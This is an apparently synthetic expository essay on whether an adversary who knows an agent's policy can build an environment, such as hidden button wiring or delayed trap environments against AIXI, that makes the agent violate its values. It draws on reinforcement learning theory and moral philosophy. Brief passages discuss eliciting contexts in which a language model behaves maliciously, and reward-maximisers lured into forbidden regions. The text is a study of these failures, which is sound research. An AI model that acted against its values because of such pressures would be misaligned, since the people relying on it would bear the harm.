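# Can an adversarial environment make any agent act against its values?

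## The question and the model behind it

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. Much of the theory of agents studies how well an agent can do in an environment that nobody has chosen to work against it. Here, an adversary chooses the environment, and is usually assumed to know exactly how the agent behaves. The question is whether, for any agent and any values it holds, there is always some environment, partly hidden from the agent, in which it acts against those values. The subject draws on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), game theory and the philosophy of rational choice. Many of the proofs concern an idealised agent called AIXI.

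Suppose an agent that values saving lives faces two buttons that look alike. One sends medicine to a hundred patients, and the other destroys the medicine. The agent can press only once, and if it presses neither button, the patients die anyway. The person who wired the buttons had read the agent's program and knew it would press the left one, so they wired that one to destroy the medicine.

The agent reasons soundly and its values never change, yet it kills a hundred people whom an agent with the same values and the opposite habit would have saved. Whether it is acting against its values or is only unlucky depends on how we define a violation, which needs its own discussion. The formal model comes first, because most of the confusion about the question is about who knows what, and when.

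### Policies, histories and environments

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns $e_t$, which consists of an observation and, in models that use rewards, a reward $r_t$. The history before step $t$ is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's policy as a rule $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ that gives the probability of each next action after any history. An environment is a rule $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

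Multiplying the two rules together, step by step, gives the probability of any history at all:

$$\mu^{\pi}(h_{\le t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

A policy specifies how the agent acts after every possible history, including histories that never occur, so the adversary can work out the press in advance without running an experiment. For the same reason, "the agent" and "the policy" are nearly interchangeable in this literature, as Leike says explicitly.

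The policy $\pi$ does not appear inside $\mu$, so the environment responds only to the agent's actions. The adversary uses its knowledge of the policy once, before step 1, to choose $\mu$, which then stays fixed. Leike calls this the dualistic model, in which the agent affects the environment only through actions, and the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards. This assumption is accurate for a chess program but often false for a machine whose hardware is part of the world it acts on. Environments that predict or rewrite the agent fit the model poorly and need separate treatment.

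A policy may also choose at random. Suppose the agent presses the left button with probability $q$ and the right button otherwise. The adversary knows $q$ but not which button the agent will press, so it wires the more likely one to destroy the medicine. The agent then fails with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. Randomising can therefore lower the probability of failure from 1 to one half, but no further.

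"Partly hidden" also has a standard formal meaning. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment has a set of states $S$ that the agent never sees directly. Each action moves the environment from state $s_{t-1}$ to a new state $s_t$ with probability $\nu'(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$, and the agent then receives a signal $e_t$ with probability $\nu''(e_t \mid s_t)$. In the button case, the hidden state is the wiring, and both possible wirings produce the same signal until the button is pressed. If the last signal and the current action always determine the probabilities of what comes next, the environment is an ordinary Markov decision process with nothing relevant hidden.

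Modeling the environment as a POMDP does not narrow the question if the POMDP can have infinitely many states. Leike notes that any environment becomes a POMDP if we treat whole histories as its states. Only the restriction to finitely many states excludes any environments.

An agent that knows the POMDP but not the current state can still plan. It assigns each state a probability and updates these probabilities, called its belief, with each signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the standard fact that every finite POMDP becomes fully observable if one treats beliefs as the states. If the agent faces two buttons it can't tell apart, its belief might be fifty-fifty, and planning over beliefs won't improve those odds. The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know which POMDP it is in, or whether it is in one with finitely many states.

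### AIXI

For that situation the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proposes AIXI. The agent wants reward, so the definition starts with a measure of how much reward a policy can expect. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount $\gamma_k$ says how much a reward at step $k$ counts. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, after history $h_{<t}$, is

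$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k.$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The discount is usually geometric, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry about 99 per cent of the weight, so later rewards hardly matter to the agent. If saving the patients brings reward 1 at every step from then on, and destroying the medicine brings 0, the two presses have values 1 and 0.

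Somebody who knew $\mu$ would simply choose the policy with the highest value in it. AIXI does not know $\mu$, so it puts a weighted average of all computable environments in its place, the universal mixture:

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}), \qquad w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ gives those observations and rewards in response to those actions, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, which formalises Occam's razor. As observations arrive, weight shifts towards the environments that predicted them better. AIXI is the policy $\pi^*_\xi$ that maximises $V^\pi_\xi$.

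Put AIXI before the buttons and suppose that only two programs matter. The one in which the left button saves the patients is 10 bits long, and the one in which the right button does is 12 bits long. The weights stand at four to one, so pressing left has value 0.8 under the mixture, pressing right has value 0.2, and AIXI presses left. An adversary who can do the same arithmetic installs the 12-bit wiring. AIXI had not ruled that wiring out. It had given it a probability of one in five, which was reasonable on its own terms, and it loses everything. (Program lengths depend on the programming language, so AIXI is really a family of agents, one per language, and some languages produce very bad ones.)

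Nobody can run AIXI, because its sum covers every program and no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce their next output. Hutter described the agent as computable only asymptotically, but Leike later proved that no procedure settles on AIXI's own choices, even one that can run forever and keep revising its answer. Such procedures do exist for policies whose value is within any fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. Hutter also defined a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$ per step. Its computation time per step is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$ when $l$ is only 100 bits.

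AIXI is worth studying mainly because it rules out two ordinary explanations of failure. When a real system does something disastrous, we can usually say that it had too little computing power or never considered the right hypothesis. AIXI has unlimited computation, and its mixture gives some weight to every computable environment, including the adversary's. If it still goes wrong, something else is responsible, and a proof can isolate the cause.

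Hutter claimed that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but this claim has not held up well. He based it partly on AIXI being Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that in the class of all computable environments, every policy has this property, however bad it is.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, also objects that models such as AIXI are unrealistic. They assume unlimited computation, perfectly observed rewards, or a clean boundary between agent and world, and the agenda argues that none of these assumptions holds for advanced systems embedded in the world. The first two do little harm here because they favour the agent. An adversary who can beat an agent with those advantages should not find it harder to beat one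 without them. The clean boundary is a more doubtful assumption because it also shields the agent from attacks that a real one would face. In any case, defeating AIXI does not by itself show that other kinds of agent can be defeated.

### Every agent, one environment, a random environment

"An adversarial environment can defeat any agent" has at least three readings that are easy to confuse. In what follows, $D(\pi,\mu)$ means "policy $\pi$ acts against its values in environment $\mu$".

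On the weakest reading, every agent has some environment that defeats it: $\forall \pi\, \exists \mu\; D(\pi,\mu)$. The adversary sees the agent before choosing the environment. The buttons work this way, and so does Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, which has two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and two actions, 0 and 1. In $\mu_i$, taking action $i$ first leads to reward 1 at every step, and taking the other action first leads to reward 0 at every step. An agent that knows which environment it faces collects $m$ over a lifetime of $m$ steps, but whichever action an uninformed agent takes first, there is an environment in which it collects nothing. Hutter concluded that no policy can come close to the best possible total in all environments, and that this includes his own agent, AIXI. He added that, counted differently, the agent has made only one wrong decision. He also argued, fairly,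 that a single mistake made with too little information doesn't deserve much blame, though this doesn't help the patients.

On a much stronger reading, a single environment defeats every agent: $\exists \mu\, \forall \pi\; D(\pi,\mu)$. The adversary must then choose the environment without seeing the agent. The button example doesn't support this reading, because under either wiring some policy saves everyone. To support it, both buttons would have to destroy the medicine, and then it would be hard to blame the agent for the deaths. If a fair environment is one in which at least one policy respects the values in question, an environment that defeats every agent is unfair by definition, so this reading must be dropped if the question is about fair environments.

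The random environment lies in between. The claim is that there is some probability distribution over environments, and some $p > 0$, such that every agent has probability at least $p$ of meeting an environment that defeats it. Suppose a coin flip decides how the buttons are wired. Every policy then destroys the medicine with probability exactly one half, and the adversary doesn't need to know anything about the agent. Adding more buttons makes failure more likely. Another example of Hutter's has $N$ possible outputs, of which only one is correct, and he showed that any policy errs on its first $N-1$ attempts in at least one of the $N$ environments. If the correct output is drawn uniformly at random, the first attempt fails with probability $1 - 1/N$, and the average number of failures before the agent finds the answer is at least $(N-1)/2$. Each of the $N$ environments is fair. In Hutter's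 version, an agent that guesses wrong loses one reward and can try again. If a wrong guess were fatal, any agent facing a thousand buttons would die with probability 999 in 1,000.

If a randomly drawn environment defeats a policy with positive probability, then at least one of the environments that could be drawn defeats it, so the random claim implies that every agent has an environment that defeats it. The converse requires a condition. If a finite list of $N$ environments contains, for each deterministic policy, one that defeats it, then a uniform draw from the list defeats each of those policies with probability at least $1/N$. With an infinite list, the probability may be positive for every policy without there being a positive lower bound that holds for all of them.

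A random choice among environments is itself an environment. If the wiring is a hidden state set by a coin flip at the first step, the result is a single POMDP. Leike proves that a policy's value in such a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the components, so every policy scores one half here. In that sense, one environment defeats every agent half the time. The agent's regret, which is the best policy's score minus its own, is still zero because no policy could score higher. Compared with someone who can see the wiring, the agent falls short by one half. The death toll is the same under both comparisons, and it is not obvious which one the question should use.

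### Is there a general theorem?

The weakest reading, that every agent has some environment that defeats it, seems to have no published theorem, at least for arbitrary agents with arbitrary values. The closest informal statement is a short web page, *Unsuccessful agents*, which lists kinds of environment that can keep an agent from achieving what it values. The agent may be cut off from the world, unable to observe the things it cares about, or unable to represent its environment with the models it has. The last kind is an adversarial environment that deduces what the agent is trying to achieve and does the opposite. The page offers no proof, because its main claim is that a real utility-maximising algorithm in such an environment is still an agent.

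The existing proofs are narrower. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* proves that AIXI is sometimes only suboptimal, in a specific technical sense, and extends the result to any agent of that type with a fixed prior. These agents all maximise expected reward, and an agent can fall short of the optimum without acting against its values.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* constructs an adversarial environment by adding to a POMDP a resource worth more than any legitimate reward, which the agent can reach only by passing through a designated region $C$. In the altered POMDP, the unique optimal policy enters $C$ with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the values in question condemn entering $C$, every optimal reward-maximiser violates them there, and the adversary needs to know only that the agent maximises reward. A remark in the paper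 extends its inequalities from POMDPs to environments that depend on the whole history. The result does not apply to an agent that cares about something besides reward and stays away from the resource.

For trained language models, the question has become how to find a context in which the model behaves badly. The post *eliciting bad contexts* considers a model that behaves innocuously in one context and would behave maliciously in a related one. It assumes that the second context exists and asks for a method that produces it from the first.

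In its agenda, UK AISI approaches the problem from the opposite direction. It asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even when the environment contains traps (situations from which lost value can never be recovered) and even when the true environment lies outside everything the agent considers possible. UK AISI lists this among the questions for which it knows of no prior work. Hutter's heaven and hell environments already rule out the simplest version of this guarantee, because a policy that takes action 1 first with probability $q$ has expected regret $qm$ in one environment and $(1-q)m$ in the other, and the larger of the two is at least $m/2$. Any positive answer will therefore have to restrict the environments or measure regret against a weaker benchmark.

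Perhaps nobody has written down the general theorem because it is too easy to prove for some kinds of values and false for others. If an agent's values rank outcomes, and the adversary can attach any outcome to any action, the button argument proves the claim in two lines for every deterministic policy. But if the agent's only value is never to press a red button, and it can always do something else, an agent that never presses red buttons keeps to that value in every environment, whatever the adversary hides or rewires. The answer therefore depends on what kind of values the agent has.

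## What counts as acting against one's values

A value system can be a ranking of outcomes, a rule about actions, or both. In the button case, the agent that destroys the medicine clearly brings about an outcome it ranks low, but it is less clear that its action is wrong by its own values. "Acting against one's values" can mean at least three things, and an adversary's chances of causing it are different for each.

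### Three kinds of violation

An *outcome violation* is an action that leads to an outcome the agent's values rank below one it could have secured. What the agent believed doesn't matter. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* evaluates agents in this way. A utility function $U$ gives a number to each history of the world's states, and the value of an agent function $f$ in an environment $E$ is

$$V(f,E) = U(\mathit{effects}(f,E)),$$

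where $\mathit{effects}(f,E)$ is the sequence of states that the agent's actions bring about. The utility function is external to the agent, which need not contain any representation of it. Even a thermostat can commit an outcome violation, once somebody supplies the ranking.

A *forbidden action* is one that the agent's values rule out regardless of its consequences. The history and the action alone must determine whether the agent has broken the rule, as they do for "Never press a left-hand button". The rule "Never destroy medicine" is worded as a rule about actions but fails this test, because which press destroys the medicine depends on the hidden wiring. Compliance with many ordinary prohibitions, such as the one on killing, also depends partly on facts beyond the history and the action, so an adversary who controls those facts partly controls whether the agent has complied.

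An agent commits a *violation by its own lights* when it takes an action that is worse than an available alternative according to its own values and beliefs at the time. The definition doesn't depend on what the actions would actually cause.

Suppose the agent gives the left button the same 0.8 chance of saving the hundred patients that AIXI gave it. It then expects pressing left to save 80 people on average and pressing right to save 20. The adversary has again wired the left button to destroy the medicine. If the agent presses left, it commits an outcome violation, because pressing right would have saved everyone. But it hasn't violated its values as judged by its own beliefs, and it hasn't taken a forbidden action unless it has a rule against pressing the left button.

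Now suppose its hand slips and it presses right. All hundred patients live, which is the best outcome available, and yet the action was worse by the agent's own lights, by an expected 60 lives. Or suppose the agent does have an absolute rule against left-hand buttons, the wiring is friendly, and it presses left anyway. It saves everyone by a forbidden action. (If it knew which button it was pressing, it also violated its values by its own lights, since the rule is one of those values.)

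### The agent that is never wrong by its own lights

An expected-utility maximiser gives each possible state $s$ a probability $b(s)$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of $\sum_s b(s)\,U(a,s)$. Judged by its own beliefs, it would act against its values only if it picked an action when another had a higher sum, which by definition it never does. The same is true of AIXI, which Hutter defined as a maximiser of expected reward. The adversary can change the sums by hiding facts and sending misleading signals, but the agent still picks the action with the highest sum.

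This guarantee does very little to protect the patients. If the button killed a million people instead of a hundred, the maximiser would still press it for the same reason. The argument also holds when the maximiser's beliefs are unreasonable. A maximiser that is certain poison is medicine will hand out poison without acting against its values by its own judgement.

The argument requires that a best option exists and that the agent can work out what each option is worth before choosing. The second condition is hard to meet when the environment reacts to a prediction of the agent's choice. The argument doesn't apply to agents that don't maximise or whose preferences are incoherent.

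Philosophers have long disputed whether people ever knowingly and freely violate their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes Socrates's claim in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who knows or believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. If Socrates was right, no environment can make someone who sees the better course violate their values in this way, but if he was wrong, an adversary might do so with a well-placed temptation.

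### Two senses of "ought"

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether the right act depends on the facts or on the evidence. The central case comes from Donald Regan, and Frank Jackson recast it as a medical decision. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) discusses Michael Zimmerman's version, which adds numbers. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will certainly cure him partially. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and on her evidence each is equally likely to be the cure. Giving no drug will leave him permanently ill. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100.

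| Choice | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 | 150 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 | 150 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Jill should surely prescribe drug B. If $p$ is her probability that A is the cure, A has expected value $150p - 100$, which exceeds B's 40 only when $p$ is above 14/15, or about 93 per cent. Yet she knows that B is not the best drug for her patient, because whichever of the other two is the cure would have done 10 points better.

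So prescribing B is an outcome violation in both possible environments, and Jill knows this when she prescribes it. A reckless doctor who always prescribes A commits an outcome violation in only one of them, but there she kills the patient. Jill's sensible choice guarantees an outcome violation even without an adversary. To judge how badly an agent can go wrong, we therefore have to consider the size of its outcome violations. The last column of the table shows this size, and by that measure the adversary can make Jill lose at most 10 points.

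Objectivists hold that Jill ought to do what is in fact best. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, counts G. E. Moore and Fred Feldman among them. Prospectivists, including Jackson, Zimmerman and Mason herself, hold that she ought to do what is best given her uncertainty. Jackson argues that the fact that an act would have the best results can't guide anyone who doesn't know it. Zimmerman argues that prescribing B can't be wrong, because Jill is conscientious and does it deliberately, and a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Feldman discusses a case with the same structure and still maintains that the doctor ought to prescribe the drug that would actually be best.

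Smith thinks Zimmerman's argument proves too much. She describes another doctor, Harry, who has three options, with worst outcomes valued at −30, −110 and −160, and no idea of the probabilities. A senior colleague reliably tells him that the option with the mildest worst outcome does not have the highest expected value. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious doctor would still choose that option. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the prospective view would then have to be replaced by a rule of minimising the worst possible loss, and presumably that rule by one that needs even less information. Mason answers that the example fails if what is prospectively best depends on the beliefs an agent actually has, because the colleague's remark then describes what is prospectively best given the colleague's beliefs, not Harry's.

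We could also keep both senses of "ought". On this view, Jill objectively ought to give the drug that cures and subjectively ought to give drug B. Zimmerman rejects this because Jill wants one answer to her question, but it works here because nobody is asking for advice. An outcome violation is roughly a failure to do what one objectively ought to do, and a violation by one's own lights is roughly a failure to do what one subjectively ought to do.

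The prospective view falls between the two. Mason points out that an account of what is prospectively best can use either the beliefs, probabilities and values the agent actually has or those a reasonable agent would have in its place. An agent with absurd beliefs can act perfectly given its own beliefs and values and still do what no reasonable agent would. This distinction matters for AIXI because its initial beliefs depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

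### When every option is wrong

In Jackson's case, at least one choice is beyond reproach on any given theory, but some situations may offer no such choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Its hardest example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will be killed, and adds that both will die if she refuses. The guard is an adversary who puts her in this dilemma without hiding anything from her.

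Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for real dilemmas. One argument for this view derives a contradiction from any case where two incompatible acts, $A$ and $B$, are both obligatory. It is natural to assume that if the agent ought to do each, she ought to do both. But "ought" implies "can", so it is false that she ought to do both. Among philosophers who believe in dilemmas, E. J. Lemmon rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can", and Bernard Williams rejected the inference from "she ought to do each" to "she ought to do both".

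The other argument assumes that if doing $B$ makes $C$ happen, and $B$ is obligatory, then $C$ is obligatory too. Doing $B$ means not doing $A$, so the agent ought not to do $A$, although she also ought to do it. A defender of dilemmas must deny the assumption or accept that an act can be both required and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the better argument for opponents of dilemmas, because its principles are more plausibly true by their meaning alone.

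Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist usually say that Sophie has a single duty, to save one child or the other, much as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either. Believers in dilemmas point to the guilt she would rightly feel whichever child she chose. That guilt is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also feel guilty when they are not at fault. The same encyclopedia entry describes a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled skids under the car. The driver did nothing wrong, but we would think it strange if he felt nothing worse than regret. Likewise, if the agent at the buttons has feelings, it could appropriately feel guilty without having done wrong.

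Whether an adversary can create a dilemma depends on the kind of values the agent has. A ranking of outcomes can't produce a dilemma if it has no cycles and there are finitely many options, because at least one option then has nothing ranked above it. When Sophie saves one child, for example, no available outcome is better. Rules about actions, however, can forbid every available option. Philosophers call this a prohibition dilemma and usually class Sophie's case as one. Some think the logical principles above may rule out conflicts between duties but still allow prohibition dilemmas.

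The philosopher Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Consistency in this sense gives little protection against an adversary, who will choose a world where people can't obey them all.

### Fairness

Whoever is right about dilemmas, we learn nothing about an agent from an environment in which every policy violates its values, because any agent would fail there. The question is substantive only when the environment is *fair*, meaning that at least one policy respects the values in question. An agent that follows such a policy doesn't act against those values, so no single fair environment can make every agent do so.

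Whether an environment is fair depends on what counts as a violation. Imagine an environment in which the agent names a whole number and that many people live. Whatever number it names, it knows a higher one would have been better. Even a perfect maximiser must violate its values by its own standard, because there is no maximum to choose. The environment is unfair by that standard, but it is fair to an agent whose only value is a rule against naming odd numbers, since that agent can name an even one.

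The condition also has to apply from the first step. Someone who has made two incompatible promises can no longer keep both, but the environment was fair because they could have avoided the conflict by not making the second promise. Alan Donagan denied that the world can force a dilemma on an innocent agent, but accepted that people can create dilemmas by their own wrongdoing. An adversary may be able to lead an agent into such a position even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

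More awkwardly, mixing fair environments can produce an unfair one. Each wiring of the buttons is fair, since pressing the right button saves everyone. But if a hidden coin flip selects the wiring, no policy is certain to avoid an outcome violation, so the combined environment is unfair by the strict standard. We can require certainty and exclude such cases, or allow them and consider the probability of a violation. Allowing them seems better, since most real hazards are of this kind.

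One might also object that the standard is too generous to the adversary. A policy that presses the right-hand button exists, but the agent cannot know that it should follow it. In the same sense, anyone can open a safe by entering the correct combination. A stricter condition would count only *realisable* requirements, which some single policy satisfies whatever the environment does. "Save the patients" is not realisable here, because no single policy succeeds under both wirings. This condition would make the adversary's task harder, but it would also exclude the cases in which a hidden fact causes the harm, and those are much of what the question is about.

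Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values, use the word "fair" differently. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a way of choosing when others can predict one's choice, calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. A footnote describes a difficult case for this definition, a game in which somebody keeps a copy of an agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while others may win. According to the paper, the game is intuitively unfair to her, but it is unclear how to turn that intuition into a general rule.

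Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives an example that makes the difficulty harder to dismiss. An agent chooses between a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box. The agent knows that the opaque box is empty if a particular decision theory permits taking it and contains \$2,000 if the theory does not. Agents who follow that theory do worse than they could have, while followers of another theory can do better. Skalse points out that the problem is winnable and that the payoff depends only on which box an agent takes, not on which theory it follows.

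Skalse also considers the reply that the theory's recommendation may still be correct. If it recommended the opaque box, its followers would leave with nothing, so \$1,000 is the most they can get by following it. That may show that the theory is rational, but its followers still get no more than \$1,000. When ranking decision theories, it may be right to disregard a problem aimed at one of them. But someone who asks whether a hostile environment can make an agent do terrible things can hardly exclude environments because they are aimed at that agent. The weaker condition, that some policy succeeds, is therefore the appropriate one here.

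### The agent that always does the same thing

A constant agent takes the same action after every history. One that never presses a button is as safe from breaking a rule against pressing red buttons as the agent that avoids red ones, and it needs no intelligence to be safe.

Under a ranking that puts saving lives first, the same behaviour is an outcome violation under both wirings, because one of the two buttons would always have saved the patients. An agent that pressed a button blindly would commit a violation under only one wiring. The adversary can raise the stakes as far as it likes by making more lives depend on an action the agent never takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* observes that an agent could have prevented the bad result whether they did the harm or allowed it. An omission can even guarantee a death, as when a plant dies because the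 only person able to water it doesn't.

Many moral philosophers still think the difference matters. Warren Quinn held that it takes much stronger considerations to justify doing harm than allowing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* discusses several rival accounts of the distinction, including Quinn's, which rests on the contrast between action and inaction. The formal model has no such contrast, because the agent outputs some action $a_t$ at every step and "do nothing" is one of the symbols it can output. If an agent is to treat harm by omission more leniently, its value system has to specify which symbol counts as doing nothing.

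In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure the harm an action causes against a default action. The harm is how much better off the affected person would have been under the default, averaged over what might have happened. In their example, half of untreated patients die. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent. With no treatment as the default, the first causes no harm and the second has a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered without it.

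A ranking by survival alone treats the two as equal, so an agent that maximises survival may choose the one that kills. Richens and colleagues prove that, for almost any utility function, the way actions lead to outcomes can be changed so that a maximising policy does needless harm of this sort. When the agent maximises the person's own utility, this requires the harmful action to have exactly the same expected utility as a less harmful one, so an agent that broke ties in favour of less harm would avoid the problem. But they prove a similar result for every objective that depends only on what happens and not on what would have happened otherwise, provided there are at least two alternatives to the default.

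By this measure, a constant agent whose one action is the default causes no harm in any environment, because its action can't leave anyone worse off than the default would. The hundred patients die, but the measured harm is zero. If the default is instead what a competent doctor would have done, which Richens and colleagues consider the natural comparison for medical negligence, the same inaction causes harm equal to a hundred deaths. Isaac Asimov's fictional law for robots, which they quote, forbids a robot to harm humanity or, "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". The first half might be made into a rule that a motionless robot always obeys, but compliance with the second half depends on what happens in the world. An adversary can make the motionless robot break it just by arranging a disaster that the robot could have prevented by moving.

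## Environments that set a trap for a known agent

The motionless robot is easy to defeat because anyone can predict what it will do next. An adversary who has read an agent's deterministic policy can predict that agent too, even if it is far cleverer than the robot. For the simplest trap, the adversary only needs to know the agent's first action.

### Reading off the first action

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter turn this into a short proof about AIXI (Corollary 14). They start from Hutter's heaven and hell example, where the first action determines all later rewards, but they choose the environment based on the agent.

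AIXI's policy specifies a first action, $a^*$, before AIXI has observed anything. Let $\nu$ be the environment in which taking $a^*$ first brings reward 0 at every step, and taking any other action first brings reward 1 at every step. AIXI takes $a^*$, so its value in $\nu$ is 0. Every policy that begins with a different action has value 1. With ten actions available, an agent that picked one at random would have value 0.9. The argument doesn't depend on how AIXI chose $a^*$, so it applies to any deterministic policy with at least two available actions.

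The corollary itself is about measuring intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test uses the same weights as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter change the weights of the test. They give $\nu$ a share of $1-\varepsilon$ and leave the old mixture $\varepsilon$, so that every computable environment still counts for something. AIXI now scores at most $\varepsilon$, and any policy with a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is at most 0.001 against at least 0.999. (They get a similar collapse by leaving the test alone and giving AIXI a "dogmatic prior", which makes it afraid to depart from some fixed policy.)

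### A trap that waits

A careful agent might choose a harmless first action because it has the least information then, but an environment can delay its trap until a later step. Leike and Hutter use a delayed trap to prove their Theorem 18, which states that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments.

They suppose that some rival does at least as well as a policy $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose differently after some history $h'$ that both can reach. Let $j$ be the next step. Leike and Hutter's environment $\mu$ replays the observations and rewards of $h'$, written $e'_1,\ldots,e'_{j-1}$, whatever the agent does. From step $j$ on, the reward depends only on whether the agent's action at that step was the one $\pi$ takes after $h'$:

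$$\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t<j \text{ and } e_t = e'_t,\\ 1 & \text{if } t\ge j,\ a_j = \pi(h') \text{ and } e_t = (0,1),\\ 1 & \text{if } t\ge j,\ a_j \ne \pi(h') \text{ and } e_t = (0,0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each pair gives the observation, which is always 0 from then on, and then the reward. In $\mu$ the rival scores lower than $\pi$ by $\Gamma_j/\Gamma_1$, the share of the discount weight that falls on step $j$ and later. So the rival doesn't match $\pi$ in every environment, and $\pi$ is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they defend $\pi$ against its rivals.

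To trap $\pi$, the adversary swaps the two rewards. Suppose an agent won't press either button until it has watched thirty deliveries of medicine arrive safely, and then presses the left one. The adversary lets thirty deliveries arrive and wires the left button to destroy the next delivery. The adversary could also build a trap around any other observations, because a deterministic policy has exactly one response to each sequence of observations.

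Delaying the trap reduces the damage if the agent discounts the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, step 31 and everything after it carry $0.9^{30}$ of the weight, or about 4 per cent, so a trap that starts there does little damage as the agent measures it. The delay doesn't reduce the damage in this way for an agent that counts lives without discounting them.

The hidden state of this environment is little more than a step counter. The environment needs a starting state, a state for each of the $j-1$ replayed observations, and a heaven state and a hell state, neither of which has an exit. That makes $j+2$ states, or three if the trap is at the first action, so the environment is a finite POMDP. The agent's action matters only at step $j$, where it determines whether the environment moves to heaven or hell.

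The environment $\mu$ is still computable when the agent is not. No program can reproduce AIXI's whole policy, but the environment contains only one action from that policy, the one after $h'$, and a program can store a single action however hard it was to find. Leike and Hutter note that once the history and the action are fixed, some program computes $\mu$.

The proof shows that the program exists but not that anyone can find it. Although the environment is computable, choosing it requires knowing what AIXI will do, and no general procedure can determine that. One participant in an online discussion of these results, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, therefore goes too far in taking Corollary 14 to imply that even a computable adversary could defeat AIXI. An adversary limited to ordinary computation might know that one of two three-state environments traps AIXI but be unable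 to tell which, though a guess would still succeed half the time.

### Values other than reward

The trap doesn't depend on rewards, though they are convenient for proofs. It works for any values that rank outcomes if, after some history, the agent has at least two available actions and the adversary can bring about either of two outcomes, $G$ and $B$, where the agent's values rank $G$ higher. The adversary looks up the action that the agent's policy takes after that history, then makes that action lead to $B$ and every other action lead to $G$. The agent gets $B$ when it could have secured $G$, which is an outcome violation. The environment is fair because a policy that differs from the agent's at that one point gets $G$.

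These assumptions can fail. The agent may be indifferent to everything the adversary can still affect. More often, I expect, the adversary can't make the action it needs cause the bad outcome. For example, someone who can rewire buttons may have no way to make asking a colleague for help harmful.

The construction does not work at all for rules about actions. The agent that never presses red buttons cannot be made to break its rule, because the probability of a history is a product, and any history that contains a red press has $\pi(\text{red} \mid h) = 0$ as a factor, so its probability is zero. The agent won't press the red button even if the adversary makes every patient die unless it does.

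A policy that presses red after even one history it can reach is much less safe. The adversary can replay the observations in that history, and a deterministic agent will then press red. The environment doesn't need a heaven or hell, because pressing red is already the violation. So an adversary who wants a forbidden action has to search for a history after which the agent takes it, and there may not be one. Almost any history works if the adversary wants a bad outcome instead, provided something is still at stake.

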